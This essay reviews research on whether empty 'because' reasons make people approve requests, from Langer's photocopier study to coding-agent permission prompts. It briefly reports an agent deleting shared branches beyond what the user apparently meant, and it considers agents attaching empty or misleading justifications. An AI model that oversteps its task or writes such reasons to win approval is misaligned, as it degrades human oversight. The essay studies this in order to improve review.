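# Do human overseers approve AI actions that come with placebic justifications?

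## What is a placebic justification, and how would we know that it works?

A placebic justification is a statement that has the form of a reason but gives the listener no new information. The word comes from "placebo" and dates from 1978, when the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published experiments on whether people would let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier. Placebic justifications matter for AI because people now spend part of the working day deciding whether to approve an AI system's actions, and the requests often include a reason. If an empty reason gets approval as easily as a good one, human approval provides less protection than it appears to.

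Take a programmer who has asked a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands) to fix a bug. Partway through, the agent asks to delete a branch, which is a separate line of work inside the project. The programmer might see any of these versions of the request:

- (a) no reason at all;
- (b) "because this is needed to complete the task";
- (c) "because it was merged yesterday and has no unmerged commits".

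Programmers save changes as "commits", and merging a branch brings its commits into another branch. Git's *Branch Management*, a guide to the version-control program that most programmers use, explains that merged branches are generally fine to delete because their work is already in another branch. The ordinary delete command fails on an unmerged branch, and forcing the deletion loses the work. Version (c) therefore addresses what the programmer most needs to know, and the programmer can check it with one command, `git branch --merged`. Version (b) would fit any branch, or any other command.

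Version (c), if true, is an informative justification, meaning a reason whose content bears on whether the action should go ahead. If nobody ever merged the branch, the same sentence is a misleading justification. It can also mislead when true, because Git lists branches as merged relative to whichever branch is currently open, so "merged" might mean merged into a scratch branch that somebody will soon delete. Version (b) is the placebic justification. It does make a claim, probably a false one, since fixing a bug seldom requires deleting a branch. But the request already implied that the agent had some use for the command, so the programmer learns nothing new from the sentence.

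A false (c) should be treated separately from (b), even though both could be called bad explanations. Someone taken in by a false (c) weighed a claim and could have caught the error by checking, while someone moved by (b) had nothing to check. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) also excludes false and misleading explanations from the placebic category.

More strictly, a justification is placebic if it is equally likely to accompany a harmful request and a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful after reading a sentence equal the odds before, multiplied by P(sentence | harmful) / P(sentence | harmless). If an agent attaches "needed to complete the task" to harmful and harmless requests equally often, this ratio is 1, and the sentence should not change the reader's estimate of harm. The ratio for "No unmerged commits" is well below 1 when the agent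 has checked, but it rises toward 1 when the agent writes the sentence without checking, so overseers still need to verify reasons that have real content.

Whether a justification is empty also depends on what the reader already knows. A colleague who merged the branch herself would learn nothing from (c). *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) used empty explanations for a nutrition app. They contained "because", "since" or "so that", but added nothing about the algorithm that participants couldn't infer from the scenario. One was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

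Empty reasons come in several kinds:

- Circular: "I need to delete this branch because it has to go."
- Generic: version (b), or the nutrition app's line about the algorithm.
- True but irrelevant: "because git stores a branch as a pointer to a commit". This sounds technical, and it applies equally to the branch holding the only copy of a month's work.

A result for one kind of placebic justification may not hold for another. Shymanski and colleagues point out that their empty explanations were mostly restatements of known facts, and that tautologies and off-topic remarks might have different effects.

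### Where reviewers meet these reasons

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. When the model writes a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the surrounding software runs the command and feeds the output back, and the model writes its next step. This repeats until the task is finished. A permission prompt pauses the loop after the request, before the command runs. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with a typical arrangement. Before the agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a job, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. Reading logs needs no approval.

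Approval prompts often have a field for a reason. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents an interface to the company's coding agent. A request to run a command can include the command, the folder and a "reason", all of them optional. The person's possible answers include accepting once, accepting for the session, declining and cancelling. The format doesn't require the reason to be informative. In a public mirror of the Codex code, instructions to the model under the heading *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* call for a short question in a field named "justification". The sample, "Do you want to download and install dependencies for this project?", politely asks for permission but gives no reason.

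The branch example closely resembles a real case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic also worries that an agent could defend an action by writing something like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". If the user hadn't approved it, that justification would be misleading and fairly persuasive.

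Other reviewers are in a similar position. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis with a paragraph supporting it, a fact-checker reads a verdict with a rationale, and a programmer reads a proposed code change with a description of what it does. Each of them decides whether the output or action goes ahead.

A reviewer may also approve a request simply because a machine produced it. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight relative to other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence once the system has answered. A programmer with a strong automation bias would approve (a), (b) and (c) alike, so the wording of the reason would have had no effect.

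### What an experiment has to compare

That last case shows why approval of (b) tells us little until we know what the same people do with (a). The placebic effect is a difference:

approval rate with an empty reason − approval rate with no reason

Reviewers should see the same commands in both conditions and be randomly assigned to a version. Automation bias then raises both approval rates and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The experimenter has to calculate this difference separately for harmful and harmless actions. The invented figures below show why, assuming 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

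| Invented reviewer | Harmful approved (of 100) | Harmless approved (of 900) | All approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0 | 900 | 90% | – | – |
| Approves 90% at random, unread | 90 | 810 | 90% | 0 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary, no reason | 31 | 756 (84%) | 79% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary, empty reason | 50 | 837 (93%) | 89% | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary, informative reason | 16 | 837 (93%) | 85% | 2.5 | −0.2 |

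A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a flawless reviewer and one who never reads the requests can have the same rate. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a perfect reviewer would do the same if 3% of requests were bad. To show that people approve too much, we need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved.

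Overreliance means accepting a wrong or harmful output or action, and the "harmful approved" column counts these cases. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells good requests from bad ones. A reviewer who refuses everything eliminates overreliance but shows no discrimination. For this reason, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, pair the approval rate for unsafe requests with the rate for legitimate ones.

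The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general readiness to say yes. If H is the approval rate on harmless requests and F is the rate on harmful ones, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1). In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain that d′ measures how different good and bad work appear to the person checking it, and c marks the point at which that person switches verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls c the response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject AI advice regardless of its quality. Because "yes" means approval here, a more negative c means a greater readiness to approve.

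An empty reason raises the ordinary reviewer's approval of harmful requests by 19 points and of harmless ones by 9, while d′ stays at 1.5. The reviewer is no better or worse at spotting a dangerous deletion, but approves requests more readily. Out of 1,000 requests, 81 more harmless ones and 19 more harmful ones go through. Whether that is bad depends on how much harm a wrongly deleted branch does compared with a needless refusal. *Beyond AI advice* notes that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. But an agent can add an empty reason to any request without effort, including the most harmful one.

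(One wrinkle: the plain gap between the two approval rates shrinks here, from 53 points to 43, so someone who measured discrimination by simple subtraction would report a decline. The d′ figure relies on the bell-curve assumption. Publishing both approval rates lets readers do either calculation.)

The informative reason also raises overall approval, from 79% to 85%, but reviewers approve fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Explanations can therefore raise approval whether review gets better or worse, and showing that they do doesn't show that empty explanations do too. Testing that requires a third group. Eiband and colleagues argue for using a placebic explanation as a baseline alongside the usual baseline of no explanation, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. In the invented table, comparing only the informative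 reason with no reason would show a 15-point drop in harmful approvals, but not that the presence of a reason raised them by 19 points while its content lowered them by 34.

Real reviewers show something like these patterns. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers using a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 110 of 120 harmless ones. Another 20, who saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, approved 39 of the unsafe requests and 105 of the harmless ones. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 1.3 to 1.6. The groups are small, but this is roughly the change that added information should produce.

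*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) is the closest example of a shift in the standard of evidence alone. In the study, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, and some of them had AI help. People who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say "present" than people without AI. The estimated drop in c was 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation and uncertainty cues. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The analogy is loose, because saying that a theme is present is not the same as accepting the AI's advice, and the explanations were not empty. But the study shows that AI assistance can shift people's standard of evidence without a significant change in accuracy.

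A placebic justification can also make approval less likely. Chen and colleagues had five language models check another AI's recommendations, and longer accounts of the checking supposedly done made some of them reject correct recommendations more often. People may react differently, but an experiment should allow for the possibility that a justification arouses suspicion.

A study also needs many harmful decisions. With the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect and 5% significance threshold, detecting an increase from 31% to 50% takes about 100 harmful decisions per group, each from a different reviewer. Detecting an increase from 31% to 36% takes about 1,400. A study with ten or twenty people per group can miss a modest placebic effect, so a null result from one is weak evidence that no effect exists.

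### Why not just ask people whether they trust the system?

Much research on explanations asks people for a general rating of trust or satisfaction. These ratings are easier to collect than approval decisions, but they don't show which requests a person would have approved. A programmer might rate an agent 4 out of 5 and still refuse the one deletion that mattered, or rate it 2 and approve every request.

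Ratings are also poor at detecting empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits, with no explanations, empty ones or useful ones. One empty explanation read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", while the useful version gave the person's long lifespan as the reason. On a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. Yet the two groups that had received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. The data did not establish whether these groups differed in how much they thought the explanations had helped. The test also measured learning rather than approval.

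*Trust Me on This* (2026) similarly found that when people saw pairs of AI responses of unequal quality, their trust judgments did not always follow the quality. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which users saw explanations one at a time. Those users rated unfaithful explanations, which misreport how the model reached its answer, as just as trustworthy as faithful ones. Palod and colleagues therefore had their own participants judge whether each answer was correct, and paid them for being right.

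Eiband and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence. Their participants used an app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch, and participants later filled in a questionnaire about trust. Choosing the salad is much closer to approving a deletion than ticking "agree" on a questionnaire, because the participant has to follow the recommendation despite already knowing a reason not to.

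## What did the original experiments on people show?

The best-known evidence that empty reasons work comes from a photocopier at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe an experimenter who sat at a library table within sight of the machine and waited for someone to put their papers on it. Just before that person paid, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. The 120 participants each heard one of these requests:

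- No reason: "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?"
- Empty reason: the same, plus "because I have to make copies".
- Real reason: the same, plus "because I'm in a rush".

"Because I have to make copies" is a clear example of a placebic justification, since making copies is the usual reason to use a photocopier.

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the participant had more pages than the experimenter, and large if the participant had fewer.

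| Share who gave way | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |
| Both together | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The placebic effect was therefore 33 percentage points for a small favour and zero for a large one.

Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern. They thought people handle familiar situations by following a script, a stored sequence of events that runs without much attention. They wrote the script for the copier as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". The listener notices a polite request followed by something in the place of a reason, and agrees without examining it. Someone following the script would treat "I have to make copies" like "I'm in a rush", while someone who examined the reason would treat it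 like no reason at all.

On this account, people start paying attention again when a message has an unfamiliar form or when agreeing takes effort. If you have three pages to copy and the stranger has 20, saying yes means a long wait, so you consider the reason and find nothing in it. Langer and colleagues called the scripted response "mindless" in a fairly narrow sense, meaning that the person overlooks relevant details because the situation looks like many earlier ones. They conceded that participants might have been thinking hard about something else, and said they had no way to test this.

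The account could plausibly apply to permission prompts. A programmer who has answered 200 of them this week probably has a script for the next one, and an agent would only need to put something in the "reason" field. The safeguard seen with large favours may not carry over so easily, though. At the copier, a person who agreed to a large favour immediately had to wait. Approving the deletion of a branch takes one click whether the branch is worthless or holds a month's work, while checking it takes effort. This leaves open whether high stakes alone would make a reviewer attend to the reason.

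### How strong is the evidence from the copier?

In the famous comparison, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason, and 14 of 15 agreed when given an empty one. If the empty reason made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about .08 by a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. That is above the usual .05 threshold. If one more person in the empty-reason group had refused, the probability would have been about .21.

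Langer and colleagues reported a significant result for small favours, but they compared the no-reason group, where 9 of 15 people agreed, with the other two groups combined, where 29 of 31 agreed. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about .01 for that comparison. This is reasonable evidence that giving *some* reason helps when the favour is small. It doesn't isolate the effect of an empty reason, because half of the people given a reason heard a real one, that the experimenter was in a rush.

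The experiment is even weaker evidence that an empty reason works *as well as* a real one. Nearly everyone in both groups agreed, so the real reason could hardly have raised agreement further. With only 15 and 16 people in the groups, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction.

The script account also requires that the empty reason help more with small favours than with large ones. The estimated effect was 33 points for small favours and zero for large ones, so the difference is 33 points, with a standard error of about 19. The 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 70 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or a very large one. The estimate of zero for large favours is also imprecise, at plus or minus about 24 points. With both favour sizes combined, the empty reason adds 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11.

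(There is a small slip in the published statistics as well. For the overall effect of the type of request, the paper gives F(2, 108) = 3.02 and p < .05. The exact p-value is .053. Nothing much hangs on this, but it gives an idea of how marginal the results are.)

The size of the favour had by far the clearest effect. People gave way 38 times out of 46 when the favour was small and 22 times out of 74 when it was large. Participants were quite sensitive to how long they would have to wait, even though this experiment is the standard demonstration of mindlessness.

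The design leaves room for other explanations. Favour size depended partly on how many pages the participant had brought, so the experimenters couldn't assign it entirely at random, and the people in the "small favour" row may have differed from those in the "large favour" row. In *Generalization and truth*, a 2009 Language Log post, the linguist Mark Liberman raises a related worry that the participants were presumably a mixture of students, faculty and office staff, who may have had different amounts to copy and different copying habits. He also notes that the request without a reason was shorter than the others, and that "because I have to make copies" is so odd that people may have given way out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue. "I have to" also suggests an obligation, though a very vague one.

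A person who gives way out of pity has listened to the reason and reacted to it, but from the outside this looks the same as following a script. Benassi and colleagues (1993) raised this objection in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*. They reproduced the 1978 pattern of compliance but argued that compliance is the wrong measure of mindlessness, and they found people being mindful in situations that should have encouraged mindlessness. The pattern could therefore be real even if the script explanation is wrong.

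### Letters and memos

The same paper reports two further experiments, which tested whether people respond to the familiar *form* of a message. Neither included any reason, placebic or otherwise, so they are relevant to the script account but don't directly test whether empty reasons work. People sometimes cite them as though they confirmed the first experiment.

In Experiment 2, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and to 40 people chosen at random from the Manhattan telephone directory. One of its five questions was whether cash or credit cards were the more efficient form of exchange. The covering letter had no letterhead and was worded as either a request or a demand, with or without a signature. The experimenters assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were the familiar forms, and that physicians would respond more strongly to familiarity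 because they had more experience of correspondence.

Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with a familiar letter (11 of 20) and 32% of the others (6 of 19), a difference with a p-value of about .20. People in the random sample returned fewer of the questionnaires with a familiar letter (20%) than of the others (37%). The significant result came from comparing physicians who got familiar letters with everyone else combined.

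The breakdown by letter type also fits the theory rather badly. Physicians answered 7 of 10 signed requests but only 4 of 10 unsigned demands, though both forms were supposed to be familiar. They answered 3 of 9 and 3 of 10 letters in the two unfamiliar forms. Most of the effect therefore comes from polite, signed letters, which an attentive person might also prefer to answer. After seeing the random sample's results, Langer and colleagues suggested that office workers were probably used to different forms.

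For Experiment 3, the researchers found out which form of memo was familiar before testing it, which is a much better procedure. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another form. The paper's p < .05 holds only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided Fisher test gives about .12.

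The total is more striking than the difference, since 27 of 40 secretaries returned a memo that had no purpose except to be returned. I doubt this shows inattention, because returning a memo by internal mail takes a few seconds, and finding out who sent it and why would take longer. A secretary could read the whole memo, find it ridiculous and still sensibly send it back.

### Does the effect replicate?

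Valerie Folkes published the first challenge in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), sending experimenters to copying machines with reasons of differing quality. In Study 1, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so listeners who were only following the script should have agreed to them equally often. Folkes attributed the difference to people being less willing to help when the need is within the other person's control. Studies 2 and 3, with 42 and 96 people, included the kinds of request used in 1978, and neither reproduced the original result. In Study 4, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and concluded from their answers that they had processed the content in depth.

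Study 1 is stronger evidence against the script account than against the placebic effect. "I don't want to wait" shows the listener that the speaker has no pressing need, so it is a bad reason rather than an empty one. The result shows that people notice a bad reason, but an empty reason might still succeed because it contains nothing to object to. Studies 2 and 3 bear more directly on the placebic effect, but a study that divides 42 people between conditions would miss all but a very large effect.

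Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that these results did not change their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That fairly describes their 1978 paper, in which they predicted that empty reasons would fail for large favours. But it is too easy a defence, because any failed replication can count as a mindful occasion unless the theory specifies those occasions beforehand. They did specify in 1978 that people should be mindless when the favour is small and the request takes a familiar form. Later experiments provide some test of the first condition.

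In *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) gathered the later results, including experiments by Slugoski (1995), Pollock and colleagues (1998) and Key and colleagues (2009). They converted all the results to Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. If 60% of people agree without a reason, a d of 0.2 corresponds to about 68% agreeing when given one, and a d of 0.67 to about 83%.

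| Experiment | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Reason v. none, small favour | 0.87 |
| Langer and colleagues | Reason v. none, large favour | 0.13 |
| Folkes | Reasons pooled | −0.03 |
| Slugoski | Small favour | 0.15 |
| Slugoski | Large favour | 0.21 |
| Pollock and colleagues | Empty or real reason v. none, small favour | 0.22 (0.43 with an extra persuasion group) |
| Key and colleagues | Empty reason v. none | 0.67 |

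The best support for the original finding is the experiment by Key and colleagues, the only published direct replication that Heino and colleagues knew of. The empty reason worked almost exactly as well as the real one, which had an effect size of d = 0.69. However, Key and colleagues excluded 34 of their 163 participants, which could have changed the result considerably. They were mainly interested in personality, and expected "high self-monitors", people who adjust their behaviour to the impression they make, to give way more often to avoid a scene. According to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog summary of the research, these people gave way less often.

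Slugoski found that the effect was no larger for small favours than for large ones, which counts against the script account. Most of the other estimates are also well below the original 0.87, as one would expect if the first experiment was small and happened to produce a large difference. Several of them combine empty reasons with real ones, so they can't show the effect of empty reasons alone. The most defensible reading is that an empty reason sometimes makes people more likely to grant a small favour, probably by much less than 33 percentage points on average. A large preregistered replication of the copier experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection, would help a great deal, but nobody appears to have published one.

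Heino and colleagues also ran their own trial, with 280 Finnish vocational students who were supposed to wear an activity monitor for a week. They randomly assigned the students to get daily text messages that were either plain reminders or began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Median wear time was 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. They registered the trial only after recruitment had begun, and decided to add a second wave of participants after seeing the first wave's results. The students had also already agreed to wear the device, so the messages had to remind them of a decision more than persuade them to make one. Even so, the trial was a fairly good test of the popular idea that "because" has some general power over people, and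 its results count against that idea.

### When people are briefly off balance

A Polish experiment produced a large placebic effect, but only under unusual conditions. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, describes how he and Ryszard Nawrat asked people for money just after they had crossed a street illegally. Some of the jaywalkers had heard what sounded like a police whistle halfway across, then saw that no police officer was there. The placebic reason was "because we have to collect as much money as possible". The real reason was that the money would help pay for a holiday camp for mentally handicapped children.

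| Jaywalkers | | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No whistle | Gave without asking questions | 11% | 15% | 59% |
| No whistle | Asked for more information | 49% | 57% | – |
| Whistle, then relief | Gave without asking questions | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Whistle, then relief | Asked for more information | 20% | 8% | – |

Among people who had just had a fright, the empty reason nearly doubled the share who gave, and it worked as well as the real one. Dolinski suggests that sudden relief briefly leaves people between two plans of action, with little attention for what they hear. Among ordinary jaywalkers, the empty reason added only 4 percentage points, although the favour was small (average gifts were under two zlotys). More than half of them asked what the money was for. The giving rates leave out anyone who asked a question first, so they may understate how many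 people gave in the end.

This is the strongest evidence that a person's state of mind determines whether an empty reason works. The experiment tested only sudden relief, which is different from fatigue, so the result for startled jaywalkers may not apply to a reviewer eight hours into a shift of permission prompts. The questions from ordinary passers-by may be the more useful finding for oversight, because a reviewer whose only buttons are "allow" and "deny" can't respond to an empty reason by asking for a better one.

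### How the story grew

Popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours. In a 2003 article based on his Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people at the copier rejected requests without a reason and accepted almost anything that had the form of an explanation. A Language Log post compares this description with the actual figures. Overall, people granted nearly 40% of the requests that came without a reason, and 60% when the favour was small. They refused half of the requests with an empty reason, and 76% when the favour was large. A commenter on the post defended Kahneman by arguing that he was discussing moments of low attention, for which only the small favours matter. That is a reasonable defence of his argument, but his description would still lead readers to predict the wrong results for most of the participants.

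The simplified version has spread widely. Heino and colleagues quote a well-known textbook on influence that credits the word "because" with a "unique motivational influence". *Whispering sweet nothings*, a review of how salespeople undermine the disclosures on home loans, cites the copier study to show the power of explanations. It describes the experimenter as asking to cut in line, but there was no line, because Langer and colleagues excluded people if a queue had already formed when the experimenter arrived.

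A more basic problem with applying the study to approval of an AI agent's actions is that nobody at the copier could give a wrong answer. Letting a stranger go first is a kindness whether or not the stranger has a good reason, so a high rate of agreement is not overreliance, and the experiment has no harmful requests from which to calculate discrimination. The requests were also made face to face. Refusing someone who is standing next to you is awkward, and more so once they have offered even a feeble reason, whereas declining a permission prompt offends nobody. If the empty reason worked at the copier mainly by making a refusal feel ruder, it should have less effect when it comes from software.

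## Do empty explanations make people accept what an AI system says?

Two experiments that Shymanski and colleagues summarise fit the idea that an empty explanation has less effect when it comes from software. Liu found that placebic explanations made people more trusting when they seemed to come from a human, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. Lee and colleagues found that an empty explanation made a human content moderator seem less biased but had no such effect for an AI moderator. A third experiment in the same summary, by Pias and colleagues, is evidence against the idea. People agreed much more with an AI classifier when it came with placebic explanations than when it came with none, and agreement is closer to approval than trust is. So the awkwardness of refusing a person probably doesn't fully explain why empty explanations work.

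The rest of the evidence is less direct, and the results disagree. Some researchers used irrelevant or false text instead of empty text, and some measured trust or perceived accuracy instead of acceptance.

### The salad experiment

Thirty people, all with an IT background, planned meals with Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. For lunch, the app recommended the salad that the mother dislikes and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as a request for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which described the app's level of certainty about a meal and how it used calories and nutritional values.

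Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, and all ten cited the mother's dislike as their reason. Four of the ten people given placebic explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given real ones. This appears to match the copier result for small favours, where an empty reason worked about as well as a real one and better than none.

Groups of ten are too small to show much. If placebic explanations made no difference, a split of four against none would turn up about 9% of the time by a two-sided Fisher test. The true rate behind "4 of 10" could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The tie between placebic and real explanations is even weaker evidence, because the two true rates could easily be 40 percentage points apart in either direction. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests and said the sample was too small for anything beyond description.

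The placebic text also contained a promise that the user would get "the best result" by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the promise is relevant to the participant's decision. The mother would rather eat something else "as long as it does not affect the result too much", so the participant has to weigh her taste against the effect on her diet. All four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. People in the no-explanation group never saw the promise, so it could account for some or all of the 40-point difference. A coding agent could easily write something similar, such as "this is the safest way to proceed, because the task requires it". The first half is an unsupported claim and the second half is an empty reason, and an experiment that adds both at once can't separate their effects.

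Trust differed sharply between the groups, though each had only ten people. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had placebic explanations and all ten who had real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six who had read the real explanations. The placebic texts contained nothing about how the app processed data, so those eight were mistaken about what they had learned.

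But six people in the placebic group turned down the salad. Three put the mother's wishes first even though they knew the app promised a better result, and the other three didn't think the information was enough to override her. So at least a few people looked for a reason, found none, and refused, which their high trust ratings would not have predicted.

### Irrelevant detail and random citations

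A larger experiment used accurate but irrelevant information. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether US law graduates will pass the bar exam using a single rule: Black men fail and everyone else passes. The rule is right 93.7% of the time, which is less accurate than predicting that everyone passes (94.8%).

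The 83 participants each saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions, and judged whether each candidate would pass. All of them read that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the "AI system". One group (28 people) got no further information. A second (27) also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third (28) saw the statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates, including their real exam results. None of this revealed the rule.

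People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the first group did and were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody gave a fully correct account of how the model made its decisions.

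Correll and colleagues also report that people in the third group erroneously followed the model in 89.3% of errors, against 75.3% in the other groups. This could mean that people in the third group followed the model in 89.3% of the cases where it was wrong, or that 89.3% of their own mistakes came from following it. The first reading is more obvious, but it fits the overall results, in which participants agreed with the model 73.9% of the time and were correct 66.6% of the time, only if the model was wrong on about one profile in eight. On the second reading, the percentage would rise whenever people agreed with the model more often, even if they had become no worse at spotting its errors. Either way, more detail led to more agreement, but it is hard to say how it affected people's ability to tell when the model was wrong.

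The effect may be only partly placebic, because some of the extra agreement may have come from participants sensibly using relevant information. The supporting material is useless for judging whether the model is fair, but participants had to decide whether a candidate would pass, and the candidate's relative scores and the results of similar candidates are relevant to that. The experiment also had no group that saw the predictions without supporting material, since even the first group read about the prestigious university. It is good evidence that presenting many true facts can make a bad model more acceptable, but weaker evidence that a single empty sentence can.

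Citations are another kind of support that people can take at face value. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. People saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. Each citation appeared as a number, which showed the web address only when the reader moved the mouse over it. For 110 people, the citations were the top search results for the answer. For another 87, the software picked them at random from the citations for other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might have linked to a page about mortgages.

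Strictly speaking, a random citation is a misleading justification, because it implies support that doesn't exist. But it is close to placebic for a reader who never looks at the address, because that reader sees only that there is a reference, and the reference is as likely to appear under a wrong answer as under a right one.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their regressions don't test this directly. In the regressions, having a citation adds 0.394 points and having a random one subtracts 0.268, and both effects are significant. Together, these put random citations about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. The raw averages suggest a slightly larger gap. Answers with citations averaged 8.14 and answers without them 7.73, so if random citations scored 0.27 below valid ones, they would come out about 0.26 ahead of none.

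Both estimates are small next to the spread of individual ratings, which had a standard deviation of more than 2 points. Sampling error alone is at least 0.2 points either way, and more after accounting for each person rating ten answers. So random citations may well have raised trust a little, but the paper doesn't establish that they did. The only direct comparison with uncited answers is limited to answers whose random citations people checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for uncited answers (p = .38). That comparison probably understates the effect of random citations on people who didn't check them, because people who already doubted an answer seem to have been more likely to check.

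People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), although 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. They therefore usually didn't see what a random citation contained. Ding and colleagues measured trust, not acceptance, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether people would approve an AI agent's action. The rate of checking is probably more useful for understanding oversight, because people rarely checked even though it took only about a second to move a mouse over the citation number.

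### Where explanations did nothing or backfired

Bad explanations can also make people think less of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, with labels supposedly given by an image classifier. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw red boxes over the parts of the picture that had supposedly mattered most. The boxes covered either sensible features, such as eyes and ears, or meaningless ones, such as trees in the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the rest.

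Afterwards, students looked at 50 new photographs and predicted whether the system would label each one correctly. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen sensible boxes or none, although the systems were equally accurate. They also gave lower percentage estimates of the system's accuracy than the no-explanation group. Sensible boxes did not make the system seem more accurate than no boxes did. The lower ratings from students who saw meaningless boxes are evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes a system look good.

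Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. First, students had to rate how well each explanation accounted for the label, forty times, which made it hard to skim past a box drawn around a tree. Ding's participants had no such prompt, and most of them never checked a citation. Second, a box around a tree is a bad reason more than an empty one, much like "I don't want to wait" in Folkes's copier experiments. If you believe it, you have learned that the system uses trees to identify dogs, and you should expect it to fail on a dog indoors. Nourani and colleagues point out that such a box could also accurately report what a real classifier uses. Expecting more failures was arguably the right response, even though the accuracy the students had observed didn't justify it.

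They also measured perceived accuracy rather than acceptance. Anybody can tell a cat from a dog, so a student who thinks the classifier is often wrong will still agree with it when it is right.

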